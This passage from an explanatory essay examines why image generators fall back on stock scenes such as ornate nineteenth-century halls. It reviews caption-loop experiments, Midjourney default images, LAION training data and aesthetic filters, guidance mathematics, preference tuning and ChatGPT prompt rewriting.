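The researchers' standards also reflect a choice. In *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues give the highest score for wealth when pictures are spread equally over five levels, from impoverished to luxurious. No country's houses are likely to have exactly that distribution, and a user who asks for four pictures of a house in India may not want either extreme.

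## Pictures made with almost no instruction: caption loops and unknown words

Image generators may draw old halls for museums and libraries because of those words, or because they draw such halls whenever a prompt gives them little guidance. Two experiments help to separate these possibilities by removing most of the user's direction. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) passed pictures and descriptions back and forth between two models, and several of the final scenes were grand interiors. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen and colleagues gave Midjourney words it was unlikely to have learned, and the recurring pictures were mostly of people, birds and clouds.

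### A hundred rounds of drawing and describing

Hintze and colleagues used the image model SDXL and a model called LLaVA, which can describe pictures. Each round had three steps:

1. SDXL drew a picture from the current text.
2. LLaVA described the picture "in vivid, artistic terms", in no more than 50 words.
3. The description became the text for the next round.

Neither model had access to earlier rounds or learned anything during a run. A detail from the starting text could therefore last only if SDXL kept drawing it and LLaVA kept mentioning it.

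In *Saying the Unsaid*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a similar caption loop with GPT-4o and DALL-E 3 for five rounds, starting from a single everyday object. The object disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4% of the runs, a loss of about 6% per round. If that rate stayed constant, only about two objects in a thousand would last a hundred rounds.

Caption loops also add new details. *Learning How To Ask* (2024) gives the example of a loop that starts from "a happy day". The image model has to invent a scene, and the caption then mentions parts of it, so defaults in one picture become explicit requests for the next.

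Hintze and colleagues wanted their starting prompts to describe scenes that were as different from each other as possible. The language model Llama 3.2 wrote one-sentence scenes of up to 30 words, inspired by random word lists. A program kept a pool of 100 scenes and tried 2,000 replacements, each time dropping the least distinctive scene if the new one was more distinctive. To measure distinctiveness, a text encoder turned each scene into 384 numbers, and the program calculated the scene's average distance from its ten nearest neighbours. The resulting scenes include one about eight weary travellers at sunrise and another about an old book in a forgotten language.

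They ran each of the 100 prompts at seven temperatures, from 0.1 to 1.3, for a total of 700 runs of 100 rounds each. Temperature controls how random LLaVA's word choices are.

The descriptions quickly moved away from the starting prompts. By the end, their distance from those prompts was about 0.85 at the lowest temperatures and almost 0.87 at the highest, on a scale where 0 means the same direction. The starting prompts were about 0.90 apart on average, so a final description had nearly as little in common with its own starting prompt as two starting prompts had with each other. The change from one description to the next levelled off after about 20 rounds, at roughly 0.13 for low temperatures and 0.22 for high ones.

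### From a prime minister to a red sitting room

One run began with a prompt about a prime minister who studies strategy documents and tries to sell the public a fragile peace deal as military action approaches. Milton's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* reproduces the publisher's press release, which describes the main stages. SDXL first drew a man in a suit against a background of newsprint. By the 34th picture the scene was a classical library, and by the 100th it was a luxurious sitting room with red sofas and curtains. The pictures in between showed people reading and an increasingly grand library.

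Each change is small and fairly sensible. Newsprint suggests reading, and reading suggests a library. An ornate library looks much like an ornate sitting room with more bookshelves. The peace deal was always likely to drop out, because a picture of a man with papers doesn't show what the papers are about. Elgammal (2026), in *‘Visual elevator music’*, points out that the last picture contains no people. His title is the researchers' name for the polished, generic pictures in which their runs ended.

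In this run, an old-looking library appeared after a prompt that mentioned neither a library nor the past. Hintze and colleagues chose the run as an illustration, so it is not evidence that most runs produce one.

### Twelve themes, five of them interiors

To find out where the runs ended, the researchers sorted the 700 final descriptions with a method called k-means. It divides the descriptions into *k* groups in a way that keeps the total spread within the groups small:

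W(*k*) = Σ (distance from each description to the centre of its group)²

W keeps falling as *k* rises, so researchers usually look for an "elbow", the point after which extra groups lower W much less. Here the elbow was at 12 groups. The researchers then looked at pictures from each group and gave the group a loose label.

| Kind of scene | Themes |
|---|---|
| Interiors | Formal rooms; gothic cathedrals; pompous interior design; rustic architectural spaces; ornate palaces |
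| Outdoor places | Lighthouses by the sea; cities at night; villages and countryside; landscapes and animals in dramatic light |
| Other scenes | Sport and action; industrial and vintage subjects; domestic scenes and food |

Five of the twelve themes are interiors if the rustic spaces count, and the cathedrals and palaces closely resemble the grand rooms that generators draw for museums and libraries. The paper doesn't give the number of runs in each group, so the share that ended in interiors is unknown. Palaces could account for a fifth of the endings or for very few.

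The number 12 is also less reliable than it sounds, because k-means divides any set of texts into as many groups as it is told to make, even if the texts have nothing in common. Hintze and colleagues conclude that the runs ended in the same places whatever the temperature. They rely heavily on the fact that each temperature separately needed more groups, mostly 15 to 20, than all seven together. However, every temperature used the same 100 starting prompts, so the endings would have overlapped across temperatures even if the loop had preserved every prompt perfectly.

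The final pictures are better evidence. The paper prints all 100 endings for one temperature, and bridges, lone trees and rooms with three tall windows recur even though the starting prompts were chosen to be different. The starting prompts were about 0.90 apart on average, and calculating the same figure for the final descriptions would strengthen the case by showing how much variety the loop had removed.

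### What the training pictures can explain

Hintze and colleagues think the themes probably come from the training data, which may contain too many stock photographs and tourist pictures. In the press release, Hintze says that what the training images have in common is "what we take pictures of". This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't vary the training data. The paper presents the idea as a subject for future research.

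If SDXL and LLaVA had both learned the same captioned pictures perfectly, the training data alone would determine the result. SDXL would draw each kind of picture as often as it accompanies a given text in the data, and LLaVA would write each kind of text as often as it accompanies a given picture. Statisticians call this alternating process Gibbs sampling. In the long run, the share of rounds spent on a theme would equal the theme's share of the training pictures.

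Such a loop might stay with cathedrals for a long time, but it would eventually reach every subject in the collection, including the rare ones. In the real loop, however, the two models learned from different data, SDXL's guidance setting favours typical pictures, and LLaVA's captions had to be brief and vivid. A theme that is common at the end of the runs may therefore not be equally common in the training pictures.

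A second experiment tested the influence of the models. The researchers combined four image models with four describing models and ran each of the 16 pairs from 40 starting prompts. They then asked how much of the variation between the 640 runs depended on each model:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Describing model | 13.6% |
| Image model | 0.2% |
| Particular combinations of the two | 0.8% |
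| Everything else, including the starting prompt and chance | 85.4% |

The shares measure how much the description changed from one round to the next, not where the runs ended, so they don't rule out an explanation based on the image model's training pictures. A describing model that often rephrases things would score high even if every picture showed the same lighthouse. The distances are also calculated from the descriptions, which favors the model that writes them. The image models were also fairly similar, since one of them, SSD-1B, is a smaller model derived from SDXL.

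The result shows that the describing model affects the drift, so the image model alone can't fully explain it. Drift also occurs when language models work without pictures. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), six language models passed texts along chains of 50 steps. On average, the texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini.

The instruction given to LLaVA may affect the images as much as the choice of model. A request for vivid, artistic language encourages LLaVA to use phrases such as "opulent chamber" and "dramatic light", which SDXL would then draw. Running the same loop with a request for a plain list of visible objects would show how many of the palaces depend on the request for vivid language.

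Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, paired Stable Diffusion 3.5 with a newer version of LLaVA and gave LLaVA a narrower instruction, to describe only the person's activity or emotion. The loop settled so quickly that they used a single round for their main tests. Even one round changed the people in the images a great deal. In scenes of dance and music, the share of women rose from 23% to 66%.

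The descriptions in that study mostly used words like "person" and "they", so Stable Diffusion must have supplied most of the change. Some of the change may come from the labelling, because LLaVA labelled the generated people and human annotators labelled the originals. But the increase is so large that image models probably contribute more to the content than we might infer from the 0.2%.

Elgammal offers another explanation, that details always disappear when people or machines turn a picture into words and back again, leaving only the most stable elements. He also stresses that the narrowing happened without any training on generated images. His argument explains well why the prime minister's peace deal disappeared. It explains the red curtains less well, since a bare white room would be at least as easy to describe and redraw. The models' defaults are also needed to explain what replaces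 the lost details.

Systems from different companies share some of these tendencies. Zhao and colleagues started games with 400 pairs of objects and counted how often both objects were still present. Pairs that survived in OpenAI's system also tended to survive in those of the Chinese companies StepFun and Alibaba, with correlations of about 0.5. Training on similar web pictures could explain this, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. They also studied objects rather than buildings.

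### Whether a run ever settles

Hintze and colleagues give two differing accounts of what happens after the hundredth round. In the results section, they write that in runs of 1,000 rounds the picture reached after 100 seemed to keep reappearing, though they did not study this systematically. In the limitations section, they mention "occasional transitions between states". The press release is consistent with the limitations section, reporting that some runs suddenly switched to a different generic scene after several hundred rounds. In it, Hintze says it is unclear whether some scenes are more stable than others.

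The scenes probably tend to persist but are not permanent. A loop that keeps drawing and describing a cathedral will rarely leave the subject, but an unusual picture or an odd description can start a new drift. If so, a loop's theme at round 100 may not be its last, and a longer experiment might give different shares for the twelve themes. The number of long runs is not reported, so there is no way to estimate how often the switches occur.

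### Words that Midjourney did not know

Simonen and colleagues removed the user's direction in a different way, by writing short prompts that someone might plausibly use but that would mean little to the generator. They used a search tool to look for words that were rare or missing in a set of 5.8 billion captioned web pictures, of the kind that developers use for training.

| Kind of prompt | Number | Examples |
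|---|---|---|
| Rare or invented names | 20 | Shelan Creswell |
| Altered words | 20 | Greagoft, Shuttastfr |
| Web addresses | 20 | Those of Facebook and Wikipedia |
| Finnish and Tagalog words | 40 | *kinkku* (ham), *gubat* (forest) |
| Strings known to confuse language models | 10 | Fragments that look like computer code |
| Syllables and abbreviations | 20 | bcd, rtyu |

The web addresses fit this list less well, because Facebook's is not rare online. They are difficult because an address doesn't describe anything to draw.

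Midjourney 6.1 made four pictures for each of the 130 prompts. Two of the researchers then arranged the 520 pictures on a digital canvas, discussed which ones looked alike and named the groups. They identified ten "default images", their term for pictures that recur in response to unrelated prompts. The best known, which they call "Lady-Birdhead", shows a woman with a bird where a hat would be. Another shows a solitary woman in front of a romantic landscape. People, birds, clouds, trees and flowers appeared repeatedly, sometimes fused into strange creatures.

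All 130 prompts used the same random seed, which makes the pictures look more alike than they would in ordinary use. When the researchers changed the seed, the same prompt produced different pictures that shared only some of the motifs. The bird-headed woman is therefore partly a product of that seed, while people and natural forms in general are more likely to be a real default.

Simonen and colleagues made several other small changes to see what would remove the default images:

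- Adding a style such as cubism or oil painting to *kinkku* changed the look but kept the motif.
- Placing an unknown word in a longer prompt usually removed the default image, because Midjourney drew the words it did know.
- Two unknown words together still produced default images, but combining all 20 from one category rarely did.
- Version 6.0 gave nearly the same pictures as 6.1, while versions 5.1 and 5.2 gave more surreal ones with similar motifs.

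The second result matters most for everyday use. A single familiar word is often enough to replace the fallback.

### Default images among 757,728 pictures

The researchers also looked for default images in pictures that ordinary users had made. From four public Midjourney channels they collected 189,432 prompts of up to 25 characters, written between July 2022 and March 2025, each with four pictures. That makes 757,728 pictures. Their program worked in three stages:

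1. It grouped pictures that CLIP placed very close together, with at least three pictures in each group.
2. It discarded a group if any one word appeared in at least half of its prompts, since the shared word would explain the likeness.
3. It discarded a group if the prompts were too similar in meaning, with an average similarity above 0.3.

This left 4,715 groups with 36,243 pictures, or about 4.8% of the total. Half of the groups had five pictures or fewer, and the largest had 100. The researchers warn that this percentage applies only to their filtered collection of very short prompts.

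The figure may be too high even for that collection. Fewer than half of the prompts were in English, but the program that compared their meanings was built mainly for English. It could easily treat the Italian and English words for the same castle as unrelated, and two ordinary pictures of that castle would then count as default images. Checking a few hundred of the groups by hand, with a translation of each prompt, would show how common this error is.

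None of the ten default images from the first study appeared in the larger collection. Simonen and colleagues attribute this to the random seeds that ordinary users get. But the broader themes returned, including portraits and dreamlike scenes. Some images also showed architecture, such as intricate cityscapes, towns on floating islands and an endless staircase with a person walking up it.

In a separate test, 48 people rated how satisfied they would be with four pictures, from 1 to 7, given the prompt they saw. For two of the pictures, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with an invented word before generating the picture.

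| What the participants saw | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A woman with a raven on her head, with "raven" replaced | 4.9 |
| A picture with "leaves and flowers" replaced | 2.6 |
| A picture from the unchanged prompt | 4.6 |
| A default image from an unknown prompt | 2.4 |

The raven picture scored slightly higher than the one from the unchanged prompt, apparently because something in it could pass for a raven. There was only one picture of each kind, so the averages also reflect how much people liked those particular pictures. Still, a fallback seems to bother people mainly when they can see that something is missing. A user who asks for a museum and gets an old hall doesn't see anything missing, because an old hall can be a museum.

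### Whether the grand hall is a general fallback

None of the recurring motifs that Simonen and colleagues describe is a grand hall. This suggests that the nineteenth-century hall is a word-bound default, which depends on a word such as "museum", rather than a general default, which appears when the words give no help. The evidence is incomplete because the researchers describe selected groups and did not count the themes in all 4,715. The collection is public, so it would be easy to search it for halls, columns and glass roofs.

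A much more informal experiment offers similar evidence. In July 2023, the Wolfram Institute's *Generative AI Space and the Mental Imagery of Alien Minds* showed pictures that an image model made from random numbers instead of a text prompt. Most were textures and patterns. Among the recognisable subjects, people were by far the most common, cityscapes appeared occasionally and indoor scenes were rarer still.

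Newer generators also have default motifs for particular words. *ACVA-Bench* (2026), a test of how models draw abstract ideas, shows GPT-Image-2 repeating rings and hearts for "marriage" and open arms or released birds for "freedom". There are only three pictures for each word, but the motifs clearly differ between words.

The caption loops ended in palaces and cathedrals without a user asking for either, but SDXL still received a detailed description of up to 50 words in every round. Once a run had reached a palace, that description was of a palace. The loops therefore show that grand interiors are stable when models describe and redraw them. They don't show that a generator draws such interiors when the text means almost nothing, which is what the unknown words test. The two experiments also used different generators, so some of the difference in results may simply be between SDXL and Midjourney.

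The museum audit also supports the idea of a default tied to particular words, since the old halls disappeared completely when the prompt named a science or technology museum. The simpler explanation is that ChatGPT associates these halls with art museums and a few similar institutions. If they were a general fallback, it would have to be weak enough for a single word to remove it.

An intermediate possibility is that the hall is tied to any large, dignified room, and "museum" is only one of the words that suggest such a room. The five interior themes make this more plausible. A test could settle the question by using one generator to make fifty pictures, all with random seeds, for each of four prompts: an invented word, "a large public room", "a museum" and "an art museum". If the pictures of a large public room already had an ornate ceiling and a skylight, the word "museum" would be adding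 little more than the exhibits.

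## Where in the process a default arises

If a generator draws a nineteenth-century hall for the word "museum", that association may have formed or grown stronger at one or more of five stages: the choice of training pictures, the captions, guidance, tuning on human preferences, and prompt rewriting. Researchers have studied all five, but mostly in images of people, so much of the evidence about buildings is indirect.

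### Training pictures: shops, stock sites and a filter for beauty

The best-documented training pictures come from LAION, a non-profit organisation. Its largest collection, LAION-5B, lists 5.86 billion pictures with accompanying text from ordinary web pages, and the developers of the early Stable Diffusion models trained on parts of it. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined LAION-Aesthetics, a subset of about 1.2 billion pictures with English captions. They found that about 36% of the pictures come from 25 web domains, mainly online shops, stock photo agencies such as Getty Images, and web hosting companies.

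These sources are unlikely to show a representative sample of buildings. A stock agency needs pictures that many customers can use, and a shop is more likely to sell a poster of the Louvre than one of a village museum. Websites also copy popular photographs, so the same one can appear many times. Large museums probably supply far more photographs than small ones because they get so many more visits. All this would favour grand halls, but this is only a reasonable guess, because Taylor and colleagues did not count buildings. Using only English captions may also contribute to the American default for houses, although people write English captions for pictures from all over the world.

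Museums' own websites contribute less than one might expect to how image models depict museum buildings. Itävuori, in *The Computational Approach to Aesthetics*, searched a LAION-Aesthetics subset of eight million pictures for those from the website of Tate, the British group of art galleries. Of the 354 pictures found, 353 showed flat artworks such as paintings, and one showed a sculpture by Jeff Koons. Such pictures could teach a model what hangs in a museum but not what the rooms look like.

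The works lean towards the past, with 14 from the 1700s, 147 from the 1800s and 132 from the 1900s. The rest had no date in their text. Itävuori thinks the selection largely reflects Tate's collection, but the figures for the painter J. M. W. Turner don't fit this well. Tate holds 37,000 of his works and sketches and has digitised most of them, so they must make up at least 24% of the roughly 77,000 collection photographs on its website, but they make up only 9% of the pictures in the subset. This may be because many of the 37,000 are sketches, which a filter for attractive pictures could easily remove.

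LAION filtered pictures with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which estimates how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Only pictures with a score of at least 4.5 entered LAION-Aesthetics. Developers often refine a model on a much smaller set of about 625,000 pictures that scored 6.5 or more. The top 25 domains supply about 52% of the pictures in this smaller set, and more of those domains are sites where independent artists and photographers show their work.

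LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor largely to his own taste, choosing the design by looking at the results. About 60% of the training pictures and their ratings came from an English-language photography contest. Most of the other pictures were early AI-generated images rated by a few hundred enthusiasts.

Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art to see which kinds it scores highly. The median score was 5.73 for European paintings and 4.29 for Greek and Roman art, so more than half of the Greek and Roman pictures would fall below even the lowest cut-off. This may be one reason why generated scenes of antiquity borrow so much from later paintings and films. However, the predictor gives low scores to three-dimensional objects in general, so the low scores for Greek and Roman art may not be specific to antiquity.

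The closest evidence on buildings comes from paintings of cities. Taylor and colleagues found that realistic cityscapes, landscapes and portraits scored highest among 81,444 artworks from WikiArt. Almost 12% of the cityscapes scored at least 6.5, compared with about 4% of the landscapes.

Two painters account for most of that difference. The predictor gave scores of at least 6.5 to 208 of the 214 pictures by Édouard Cortès and 168 of the 170 by Antoine Blanchard, who both painted the streets of Paris as they looked around 1900. If WikiArt classes all their pictures as cityscapes, only about 4% of the remaining cityscapes reached 6.5, the same as for landscapes. The predictor gives high scores to romantic old streets, but the glowing shop windows may matter as much as the architecture. The predictor is free to use, so anyone could test it on a few hundred photographs of skylit halls and plain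 white galleries.

### Captions: the bare word and the usual case

LAION's captions come from the alternative text that websites add to images, partly for people who cannot see them. People who write this text often mention what is unusual and leave out what they consider normal. As a result, a word without further description appears mostly with images of what they consider normal.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured the effect for 62 jobs. They gave Stable Diffusion four short prompts for each job, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and made 500 pictures with each. They then looked at 500 training pictures per job whose captions mentioned it. With G for the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T for the percentage in the training pictures, they calculated

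Amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If women are 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those in the generated ones, their share goes from 25 points below half to 40 points below, an increase of 15 percentage points in the imbalance. The average increase for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points, so the model seemed to exaggerate the imbalances in its training data considerably.

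Much of the exaggeration disappeared when the researchers took captions into account. Captions specify gender for 68% of the female mechanics in the training data but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose 20 in every 100 mechanics pictured are women. About 6 women and 56 men would then have captions that don't mention gender, so women would make up only 10% of the pictures captioned just "mechanic". A model that reproduced those pictures perfectly would show women half as often as they appear among all the mechanics in the data.

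The gap shrank as the researchers made the captions and prompts more alike:

| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the job | 12.57 |
| Only captions without explicit words for gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

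The last result is the most informative because the prompts and captions had identical wording. The test was partly easy, since a caption that specifies a woman nearly always produces an image of one. But even for captions without words for gender, the average was only 2.05 points. The model had learned the training data fairly accurately, and most of the apparent exaggeration came from comparing short prompts with longer captions.

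In the same study, training captions with the word "president" often referred to the head of a company, a charity or a basketball team, but the short prompt mostly produced heads of state, often American ones. The training pictures whose captions were most similar to the prompt also mainly showed world leaders. Similarly, "museum" on its own could be associated with a narrower set of buildings than those in all the pictures whose captions contain the word.

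It is harder to predict which buildings the bare word "museum" would appear with. If people regard a grand hall as normal for a museum, they will leave it out of the caption, and the bare word will appear with grand halls. But someone who finds the hall remarkable may write "ornate Victorian gallery", and the bare word would then appear more often with plain rooms. Famous museums complicate this further, because a caption such as "inside the Louvre museum" needs no description of the architecture. To settle the question, a researcher could collect several hundred LAION pictures whose captions contain "museum" but no word for style or period, and record what kind of building each one shows.

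An image model's training captions cannot explain every link between a word and a picture. Stable Diffusion's text encoder learned from a separate set of captions, which OpenAI has not published. The look-alike letter experiment showed that an encoder can add a country's architecture by itself. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the encoder's contribution.

Newer models tend to be trained on longer captions. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mainly on detailed descriptions written by another model, and other developers have adopted similar methods. A long caption leaves out less, so a model has a better chance of learning that the glass roof and the word "museum" are separate things. But a five-word prompt is then unlike most of the training captions. Developers often have a chatbot lengthen the prompt, so the chatbot now chooses some of the details that earlier image models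 filled in.

### Guidance: how a lead becomes a near-monopoly

Guidance makes a picture follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the usual method. During training, they sometimes removed the label that said what a picture showed, so that one model learned to work both with and without a description. To draw a picture, the model makes two predictions at every step, and the generator combines them:

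guided prediction = prediction without the prompt + γ × (prediction with the prompt − prediction without it)

The strength γ (gamma) is 1 when there is no guidance. Above 1, the generator moves further toward the prompt than the model's own prediction would take it. Ho and Salimans write the formula with w = γ − 1, so their w = 2 is γ = 3. In their tests, stronger guidance improved individual pictures but reduced the variety across pictures.

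In theory, guidance should change the probability of a picture x for a prompt c as follows:

guided probability of x ∝ p(x | c)^γ × p(x)^(1−γ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 100%. The first factor is the picture's probability with the prompt, and the second uses its probability without a prompt.

The same formula works for whole settings if the prompt changes only how often each setting appears, and not the mix of pictures within it. As an invented example, suppose that a model gives 50% of its museum pictures a nineteenth-century hall, 35% a white gallery and 15% a converted factory. If the three settings are equally common among pictures without a prompt, the second factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. At strength 3, the halls get 0.50³ = 0.125, the galleries 0.35³ ≈ 0.043 and the factories 0.15³ ≈ 0.003. Dividing each by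 the total of about 0.171 gives the new shares:

| Strength | Nineteenth-century hall | White gallery | Converted factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 2 | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% | 2% |
| 7.5 | 94% | 6% | 0.01% |

Many programs that run Stable Diffusion use a standard guidance strength of 7.5. At that setting, a hall that appears in half of the pictures without guidance would appear in well over 80%, the threshold for a default, and a user could make thousands of museum pictures without seeing a factory. Normalised entropy, which measures variety from 0 to 1, falls from 0.91 without guidance to 0.60 at strength 3.

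The result changes if some settings are more common overall. White rooms appear in pictures of homes, offices and clinics, while ornate halls with skylights are rarer outside museums. Suppose the model draws white galleries 50% of the time and halls 35% before guidance, but white rooms are twice as common as halls or factories in pictures it generates without a prompt. At strength 3, the formula gives halls 55%, white galleries 40% and factories 4%, so halls overtake white galleries.

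Guidance therefore favors distinctive features as well as common ones. This could help explain the cobblestones behind European handbags, since cobblestones distinguish Europe from other places more clearly than a carpet does.

### Why real pictures follow the formula only roughly

The formula describes finished pictures, but the generator applies guidance to noisy ones. Mixing the two predictions at every noisy step differs from mixing the probabilities of finished pictures and then adding noise. Two kinds of picture that are easy to tell apart when clean can overlap when noisy.

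*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) gives an example with two equally common groups that hardly overlap. If the prompt names the first group, every picture in it is twice as likely with the prompt as without, so the formula leaves the shares within the group unchanged at any guidance strength. The actual generation process changes them, however, because noisy versions of the two groups overlap. According to *What does guidance do?* (2024), stronger guidance pushes the results towards the part of the group furthest from the other group. If the same happened with buildings, the generator would favour museums that look least like anything else.

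Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solved a simplified model exactly in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. In their solution, guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish each group of pictures and shifts the results towards a single picture, the one that the generator would make if it started from no noise.

A test of the second effect used FLUX-Klein-9B, a recent image model, and prompts that gave nearly even splits without guidance, such as subjects that faced left or right about equally often. The model generated pictures from 512 starting noises at each guidance strength. As the strength rose, more of the pictures matched the version that the model made from almost no noise. Only the coarse structure of the starting noise was removed for that version, because starting from exactly zero produced badly distorted pictures. The winner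 therefore depended on more than which option was slightly ahead at the start.

The theoretical papers reach different conclusions about how much variety can be lost. In the setting of *What does guidance do?*, variety tends towards zero as guidance gets stronger. Pfrommer and colleagues find a limit to the loss, and their pictures kept some variety even at high strengths. The papers make different assumptions, and those of Pfrommer and colleagues are quite restrictive. For example, they require pictures to vary by the same amount with and without a prompt, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic. The practical results all show that stronger guidance reduces variety. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (2024) found this too, with gains in realism levelling off sooner than gains in following the prompt.

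The formula is exact for generators that work with a limited set of separate symbols instead of continuous noise. *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* (2026) proves that guidance in these models produces the sharpened probabilities, because it mixes the two clean predictions before any noise is added. For other generators, the table of museum settings is a reasonable guide to the direction of the change but a poor guide to the exact percentages.

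### Tuning on human preferences

After the main training, developers often tune an image model on human preferences. People compare pictures, and a scoring program learns to predict their choices. The developers then adjust the image model to make pictures that score higher. The model can raise its average score by making better pictures or by making the same high-scoring picture repeatedly.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the loss of variety in FLUX.1-dev after tuning it on a widely used preference score with several methods. They tested it on 3,200 prompts that asked for different faces, styles, layouts and photographic tones. Higher numbers in the table mean more variety.

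| Version of FLUX.1-dev | Styles | Layouts | Photographic tones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this tuning | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| SRPO | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |
| The researchers' own method | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |

Flow-GRPO had the highest preference score and by far the least variety. Its score for styles was three-quarters lower than the original model's. SRPO produced more styles than the original model, and the researchers' own method improved all three measures, so the loss is not inevitable. The researchers also designed the test, which may have helped their method, but this cannot explain why the other three methods differ so much.

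The prompts in this test specified styles and layouts. The results therefore show how well a tuned model responds to different requests, not how much its images vary when a prompt leaves the details open. They suggest that tuning could make a museum default harder to change as well as more frequent.

The scoring programs also have defaults. Chen and colleagues found that the program they used gave high scores to smooth, glossy pictures, even when the prompt asked for something else. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether such programs also affect details that the prompt doesn't mention. They left the image models unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. With two of the scoring programs, this changed more than 80% of the pictures of Black people into pictures of people whom a classifier labelled as white, although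 the prompts had not specified race. Pictures of people at work also tended to score higher when the person's gender matched the majority in that job.

A scoring program that gives higher scores to pictures of a typical nurse may also give higher scores to pictures of a typical museum. This is only a hypothesis, since Abdel Magid and colleagues studied people, not settings. It would be easy to test directly because many of the programs are public. A researcher could take pairs of pictures that show the same curator in an ornate hall and in a plain white room, score both against the prompt "a curator in an art museum", and compare the results.

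Preference scores can influence the result even without tuning, because developers also use them to filter training pictures and to choose the best of several generated ones. LAION's beauty predictor has served both to select training pictures and to judge generated ones, so the taste of a few photographers and AI enthusiasts may have influenced the same picture at both stages.

### Prompt rewriting: who adds the clipboard

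When a chatbot rewrites the prompt, a default can come from the chatbot or from the image model. Spennemann distinguished these two sources for the ChatGPT pictures of curators and librarians by comparing each rewritten prompt with the finished picture. These pictures predate the 2025 change of image model.

The two systems had different defaults. ChatGPT left gender open in 412 of 680 prompts, and DALL-E drew a man for 308 of them, or 75%. (The paper's text gives 84.9%, which does not match its table.) ChatGPT usually asked for someone middle-aged when it specified an age, but DALL-E mostly drew someone young when the prompt left age open. ChatGPT never mentioned ethnicity, yet all but seven of the 680 pictures showed white people, so that default came from DALL-E.

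Clothing in the prompt was a less obvious source of the male default. ChatGPT put a blazer into 104 prompts that did not state a gender, and 99 of the resulting pictures showed men. Spennemann also ran one prompt ten times with the curator wearing "a tailored suit or a chic dress". Eight pictures showed a man, one a woman and one a pair. Putting the dress first hardly changed the result.

A later test by Spennemann asked how reliably DALL-E 3 drew what the rewritten prompt specified. It used 230 pictures of curators and 200 of women in cultural jobs, whose prompts specified 710 attributes in total. DALL-E 3 departed from 15.6% of them. The paper gives error rates of 6.6% for belongings, 15.0% for appearance and 32.4% for age and hair, but it counts glasses in both of the first two groups. The detailed tables allow a cleaner division:

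| Attribute | Times specified | Drawn wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 172 | 4% |
| Name tags and clipboards | 222 | 9% |
| Clothes | 208 | 24% |
| Age and hair | 108 | 32% |

DALL-E 3 was therefore fairly reliable with small objects and much less reliable with people. If it were as reliable with skylights as with clipboards, a prompt that asked for a skylight would nearly always produce one. But a building's period affects the whole room, as age affects the whole face, so the error rate for prompts that specify a period could be much higher.

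Clipboards are the only part of the setting whose origin can be traced with these data. ChatGPT wrote a clipboard, tablet or notebook into 157 of the 230 prompts for curators. In the 73 prompts where it did not, DALL-E still drew a clipboard or tablet in 39 of the pictures (53%). If those 73 prompts are otherwise typical, DALL-E alone would have drawn one in about half of all the pictures, and ChatGPT's rewriting of the prompts accounts for the rise to the overall share of 81%.

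The same calculation would work for buildings, because Spennemann archived the prompts along with the pictures, but neither of the two papers scored the rooms. A researcher would have to mark each prompt that mentions a period, an ornate ceiling, a skylight or a "grand" hall, and see what DALL-E drew when the prompt mentioned none of these. If nearly all the art museums drawn from those prompts still looked nineteenth-century, the image model would be enough to explain the default. If they varied, much of the default would come from ChatGPT's prompts.

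Evidence from other subjects is mixed. Rewriting the prompt hardly affected the apparent age of Magnani and Clindaniel's Neanderthal pictures, but it made Urman and colleagues' pictures of four countries more stereotyped. The chatbot's effect probably depends on how strong the image model's default is.

### Which stages remain in 2026

Generators still learn from pictures and captions, but outsiders know much less about this training data than they did in 2022. Stability AI named LAION as the source for its early models. Taylor and colleagues point out that for Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024, the company mentioned only filtered public data and "synthetic data". If the synthetic data include generated pictures, a new model could also inherit defaults from an older one. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* reports that Stable Diffusion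 XL gave less varied pictures than two earlier versions. The study could not test whether the training data were responsible, because most developers keep their filtering methods secret.

Guidance is still used in models that remove noise, and according to Pfrommer and colleagues, it is also standard in generators that build a picture piece by piece. Developers also routinely train a faster model to imitate a guided one. The faster model inherits the reduced variety, even if users can no longer turn the guidance down.

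Preference tuning has also become a standard step, according to *SPROUT* (2026), which proposes a more efficient way to choose its prompts. Prompt rewriting was still part of OpenAI's and Google's systems when Urman and colleagues tested them in spring 2026. All five stages can therefore still contribute to a default, though their relative importance in the newest commercial generators is uncertain.

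### From the picture back to the training data

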